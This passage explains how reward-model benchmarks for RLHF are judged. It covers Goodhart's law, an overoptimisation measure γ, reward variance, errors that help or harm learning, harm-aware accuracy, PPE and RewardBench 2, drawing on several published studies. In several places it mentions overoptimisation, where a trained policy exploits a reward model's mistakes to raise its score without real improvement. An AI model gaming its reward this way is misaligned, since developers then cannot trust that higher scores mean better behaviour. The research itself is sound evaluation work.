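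*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Kim and colleagues say that prediction of PPO gets worse, which would be the strong form. Their data fit the weak form better, with a rise followed by a plateau at roughly the level of γ itself.

The strong form could occur if someone optimised a benchmark against γ. With 14 reward models, there are only 14 values of γ to match, so a weighted sum of the results on 13 suitable problems, plus a constant, could match them all exactly, even if those results had no general connection to overoptimisation. For the ten reward models with PPO results, this benchmark would predict performance just as well as γ does, so the fault wouldn't be visible in the graph by Kim and colleagues. It would show only on new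 reward models, for which the benchmark might be worthless. Anyone who tunes a benchmark to γ therefore needs to test it on reward models that weren't used in the tuning.

Developers can also put pressure on a benchmark by tuning their reward models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suggest that the other developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues' own models are probably also more alike, which could have a similar effect, but tuning is much closer to what Goodhart warned about. Gehrmann warns more generally of a field in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimises. If a test that tracks γ became the standard leaderboard, developers would train reward models to do well on it. Its links with γ and with PPO could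 then both break down, however its designers had chosen it.

### Choosing a benchmark

γ is useful for rejecting poor designs. Every test with an r² of 0.50 or less with γ also predicts PPO poorly, and developers can find this out without training any policies beyond those whose answers they need for γ.

Once a test's r² with γ exceeds about 0.8, a higher value gives little help in choosing between designs. The six tests above that level have r² values between 0.67 and 0.83 with PPO, with no clear relation to their r² with γ. With ten reward models, the differences could easily be noise. These results give no reason to prefer a test at 0.94 to one at 0.89 because it tracks γ better, and very little reason to prefer the one at 0.89 because of its r² of 0.83 with PPO.

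Pan and colleagues recommend judging reward model benchmarks by how well they correlate with the performance of the trained policy, which is what developers care about. Kim and colleagues object to designing benchmarks directly around that correlation, because the correlation changes with the optimisation method. Evidence from PPO is more relevant than γ to a developer who plans to use PPO, but a benchmark chosen for its r² in one set of PPO runs may be overfitted to those runs.

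A benchmark that uses the three-against-three test can report both strict accuracy and the average score, because both come from the same 3,000 reward model scores. Strict accuracy spreads out the strongest reward models and is the natural choice for best-of-n sampling. The average score is a reasonable choice for PPO, although its advantage there is unproven. For code and safety, Kim and colleagues used the average score but compared it only with best-of-16 results, even though their findings in mathematics favour strict accuracy for such results.

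## How the policy and the training method change which reward model is best

Studies of how policies learn show that the best reward model for one policy can ruin another, and that some wrong scores make a policy learn faster. Accuracy and γ miss both effects because they give a reward model a single score regardless of how it is used, and they treat every error as harmful or, at best, harmless.

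γ does depend on the policy to some extent, because the answers come from one. But it depends only on how the reward model ranks those answers, whereas training also uses the sizes of the scores.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

PPO, GRPO and similar methods make an answer more probable if it scores above the average for its prompt and less probable if it scores below. In the simplest mathematical model, the policy has one adjustable weight for each possible answer, and training raises that weight at the rate

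probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

If all the policy's answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how much the scores differ using reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the average score for that prompt. A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still have almost no reward variance.

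Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score from reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Score from reward model B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Reward model A orders all three pairs correctly, while B puts the fair answer above the good one. The reward variance is 0.00004 for A and 0.22 for B. By the formula above, the true reward initially rises about 76 times as fast with B. But training with B can't raise the true reward beyond 0.5, because B favours the fair answer, while training with A would eventually raise it to 1, so the better choice depends on how long the developer trains.

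Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, and researchers usually put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale doesn't help if a reward model's scores vary widely across answers in general but only slightly across the answers this policy writes. GRPO in its usual form divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. This would remove A's disadvantage, but with a real reward model it would also magnify any noise in the small differences between scores.

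Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. This is only a lower limit on the time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The paper also proves that, for the simplified policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training with a model that orders almost every pair wrongly can be fast if that model scores a single excellent answer far above everything else.

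Low reward variance doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. With A, it would pick the same answers as with the true reward, so A's γ would be 0. A developer therefore can't use γ to detect low reward variance, however many answers they sample.

### The experiment on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts for which the policy had written the answers. A sixth reward model was a copy of ArmoRM that kept the order of the scores but made the differences between them smaller. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt.

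| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models even raised it more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. That advantage is temporary because, with longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

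After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations cover only six reward models. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five ordinary ones the same way, so the evidence that variance matters separately comes from the squeezed copy and from ArmoRM itself. That evidence supports the theory but doesn't show how often low variance is a problem in the reward models that developers use.

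In the last two columns, the reward model trained only on the policy's answers ranks best of the five on that policy's answers but worst on answers from other models. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with the opposite profile, strong on other models' answers but weak on the policy's, trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. A benchmark made from other models' answers could therefore rank these reward models in almost the reverse of the correct order.

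A second experiment used four published reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise correspondingly.

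The theory explains why the best reward model can change with the policy. If a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and every other answer the same low score, a policy that already writes the excellent answer sometimes will learn it quickly, but a policy that almost never writes it will get the same low score nearly every time and learn very little.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

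In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study which wrong scores change what a policy learns. They use the same account of how training shifts probability between answers to classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

A reward model's error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's current average reward. Training makes such an answer less likely whether it scores slightly or far below the average, so the exact score hardly matters. The exception is when the answer is excellent, because the policy should have learned to give it.

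An error is also benign if the policy almost never writes the misscored answer. The proof of this is weak for long training runs, because the maximum probability it allows for that answer shrinks exponentially with training time. The claim also doesn't hold for best-of-n sampling, which can pick a rare overrated answer once n is large enough. γ therefore penalises some errors that would barely affect a short training run.

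Beneficial errors are more surprising. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and a bad one 39% of the time, and their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.1. If the scores are correct, the mediocre answer's weight grows at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the best answer's at only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the best answer becomes less likely. As the policy settles on the mediocre answer, the average reward approaches 0.8 and learning almost stops, because the best answer is now too rare to have much effect.

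If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average drops to −0.98. Only the best answer is then above average, so training raises its probability from the start. Shang and colleagues ran simulations with these three reward values, and the policy stalled longer when the best answer was initially rarer.

They prove that the extra training time needed with correct scores grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer. But the guaranteed ratio between the two training times grows only as the thirteenth root of the best answer's rarity, so the best answer would have to become about 8,000 times rarer for that ratio to double. The result also depends on the answers having nothing in common. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one helps the policy learn the other, and a low score for the mediocre one may do harm. Real language models share their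 parameters across all answers, so similarity probably matters a lot.

Reward variance at the start of training doesn't predict this stall. In the example above, the initial variance is 0.77 with the correct scores and 0.04 with the wrong ones, yet the wrong scores lead to the best answer sooner. The variance under the correct scores collapses later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

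A reward model can harm training by scoring a bad answer above the best one. Shang and colleagues describe a subtler error, in which the reward model gives a middling score to a bad answer that the policy often produces. This can slow learning even when the reward model correctly ranks that answer below the best one.

Partial credit can have a similar effect when a program checks the answers. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to follow two instructions at once. One instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. When only answers that followed both were rewarded, the policy sometimes learned both, but in about half the runs it learned neither. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both schemes usually worked.

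### Harm-aware accuracy

The theory suggests a change to ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy here means strict accuracy on prompts with one good answer and several bad ones. Harm-aware accuracy counts a prompt as passed if

highest bad score < max(good answer's score, average score of the policy's own answers)

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's answers an average score of 2.0, the good answer 1.0 and a bad one 1.5. Ranking the bad answer higher counts as an error in ordinary accuracy but not in harm-aware accuracy, because both answers score below the policy's average and training would push the policy away from both. Computing harm-aware accuracy requires answers from the policy, but generating them takes much less compute than training.

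Under the rule, a reward model can pass every prompt by scoring everything the policy writes above every answer in the test set, even if it can't tell good answers from bad. The rule also doesn't penalise a low score for a good answer that would have improved the policy.

Shang and colleagues compared harm-aware accuracy with ordinary accuracy, which *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* had found to be a weak guide. They used 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained each policy with each reward model three times using RLOO (156 runs in all), and took ArmoRM's score as the true reward. They report that harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in true reward, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

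The table gives rank correlations with that gain, recalculated from the rounded published results. The first two columns use prompts from the policy's training set. The last uses RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM again used to judge which answers are better.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
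| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Only the two Llama policies show the improvement. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training, the two measures rank the reward models identically because its own answers score so low that the extra condition almost never applies. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.89 does. For OLMo, the reward models that did best on the RewardBench 2 prompts produced the smallest gains.

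The effect of one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, depended heavily on the policy. Of all 13 reward models, it gave OLMo the largest gain, 0.281, and Llama-3.2-3B the smallest. It made the other two policies far worse, by 1.945 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.969 for Qwen3, while the other 12 reward models improved all four policies. The accuracy of internlm2-1_8b-reward gave no sign of these losses, since its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest, and its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B was 85.0%, in the middle of the range.

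### Why the correlations were higher in mathematics

In Kim and colleagues' results for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, γ has an r² of 0.75 and a rank correlation of 0.87 with PPO accuracy. A rank correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an r² of roughly 0.16, so the difference is large on either measure.

Part of the difference between the two experiments comes from the choice of reward models. Those in the mathematics experiment ranged from good to useless, and the r² fell to 0.48 without the three weakest. The 13 in the later experiment all had accuracies between 77.8% and 86.4%, and six belonged to the same Skywork family. Their results were also close together, with gains for Llama-3.2-1B ranging from 0.35 to 0.46, excluding the one that collapsed.

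The two experiments also define the truth differently. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but Shang and colleagues used general prompts and had another reward model, ArmoRM, judge the answers. A policy that learned to exploit ArmoRM's mistakes would count as improved. ArmoRM's γ of 0.782 put it in the weaker half of reward models on mathematics, though that is little evidence of how well it judges ordinary conversation. The researchers repeated the test for Llama-3.2-1B with a Skywork reward model as the truth, and separately used a GPT model to judge the policies' answers. Harm-aware accuracy still did better than ordinary accuracy, so the comparison doesn't depend on ArmoRM alone.

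Nobody has measured γ for these 13 reward models and four policies, and it might have predicted the gains better than accuracy did. The low correlations therefore don't refute the mathematics results, but they make it risky to assume a similar r² for general prompts and a set of fairly good reward models.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Some researchers check a benchmark directly against optimised policies, without using an intermediate quantity such as γ. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from Frick and colleagues, is the most ambitious example because people judged the trained policies.

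PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with 32 answers from one model, each labelled correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since such prompts are a poor test of a reward model.

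The second part gives a best-of-n curve up to 32 samples, and PPE computes three numbers from it: the highest point, the final point and the average squared gap between the chosen answer and the best available one. Every answer is worth either 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change the gap, and the third number is the average loss compared with perfect selection. It is close to the numerator of γ, but it gives each n equal weight and stops at 32 samples instead of 1,024. The difference between the highest and final points measures the decline, which γ alone doesn't show. On the coding problems, the curves for many reward models declined within 32 samples.

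To test these measures, Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, the policy generated 16 answers, and training raised the probability of the answer the reward model scored highest relative to another of the 16. Chatbot Arena users then voted on the resulting policies.

| Policy | Arena score |
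|---|---|
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Trained with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 |
| Before training | 1178 |
| Trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models left the policy with a slightly lower score than it started with, though the drops were within the margin of error. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means that users would choose the best one about 56% of the time. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

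Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the human comparisons predicted these scores best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. The three numbers from the best-of-n curves were weaker predictors than accuracy. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary by the same team, suggests that they may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation. This suggestion is untested but reasonable, because DPO here learned from a fixed set of the original policy's answers and had little chance of finding overrated ones.

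A correlation of 0.77 over nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95, and it is among the highest of the many combinations of measure and category that the researchers tried. It also depends heavily on two reward models. On the hard prompts, for which the summary lists every score, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which came first and second. Several researchers worked on both PPE and Athene. The votes were blind, so this doesn't invalidate them, but the test needs repeating with more reward models from other developers.

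### RewardBench 2 and the match between reward model and policy

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results well but, with PPO, do little more than identify poor reward models. Scores on the factuality section were the strongest predictor of best-of-16 results, and scores on the mathematics section predicted results in both mathematics and coding well.

With PPO, the benchmark also failed in a more serious way. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage model trained from Llama 3.1. Reward models built from the Llama Instruct models, a different branch of the family, often failed to improve this policy even when they were among the best on the benchmark. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO also gave worse results. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty.

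They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from a model of the same lineage as their policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself. (The benchmark has also appeared under the name *RewardEval*.)

The work on reward variance suggests one explanation, which is that a reward model with the same origin as the policy may separate that policy's answers better, as reward models trained on the policy's own answers did in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. A difference in origin could also affect the reward model's accuracy on those answers, and the PPO results alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

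A shared lineage is not always an advantage. Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models, including one from the RewardBench 2 project built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It ranked twelfth when the policy was Llama-3.2-1B and tied for tenth when the policy was Llama-3.2-3B. When the policy was Qwen3, a reward model from the Llama family ranked first, ahead of four built on Qwen3 models. These experiments used a different training method and measure of quality, so they don't directly contradict the PPO runs, but they suggest that developers should test the lineage rule on their own policy before relying on it.

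### A check that is too small

*Personalized RewardBench* applies the direct approach to personal preferences. Each item has a question from a particular user and two answers, only one of which covers what that user cares about. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers, and human annotators rated both highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model chose correctly on at most 76% of the items in each of the three subject areas.

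The paper compares the benchmark with best-of-16 sampling and PPO, using a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters and, as the judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model. It describes the benchmark's link with the policies' quality as strong, but the rank correlations given earlier are low, and with only six reward models they can't be distinguished from zero.

The paper responds to this concern by noting that it measured each reward model's accuracy on about 1,000 items per subject. That makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but the correlation still rests on only six reward models. The comparison with rival benchmarks is also uneven, because the judge graded the policies by the same user-specific criteria that determined the right answers in the paper's own benchmark.

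### Direct checks or γ

A direct check measures what the developer wants to know, including the effects of score sizes, the policy's starting point and the training algorithm. γ leaves out much of this. If a benchmark predicts the quality of policies trained with PPO, a developer who uses PPO doesn't need a theory connecting best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning.

Training policies against each reward model takes a lot of compute. Shang and colleagues needed 156 training runs, whereas calculating γ needs none. Studies therefore compare few reward models, which is why most of these correlations are so uncertain. Best-of-n sampling needs no training either. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, used it to check a benchmark covering 49 kinds of request. A test with several worse answers per prompt correlated better with the best-of-n results than a test with only one. But checking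 a benchmark against best-of-n results misses the same things as γ.

Results from direct evaluation may also not carry over to another policy or training method. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model ranked first with OLMo as the policy and last with the three other policies, so developers who tested only with OLMo would have chosen it. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat such evaluations whenever the reward model or the language model changes.

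A developer who has already chosen a policy and a training method can first use γ, or a fixed test that tracks it, to remove the plainly unsuitable reward models. Each remaining reward model can then score ten of the policy's own answers to each of 1,000 prompts. These 10,000 scores per model show whether it bunches its scores together and, if the developer can check some of the answers, how accurate it is on the policy's own writing. Training runs with the last two or three candidates can settle the choice, provided they last about as long as the real run will, because the reward model that is better after one pass through the data may be worse after six.
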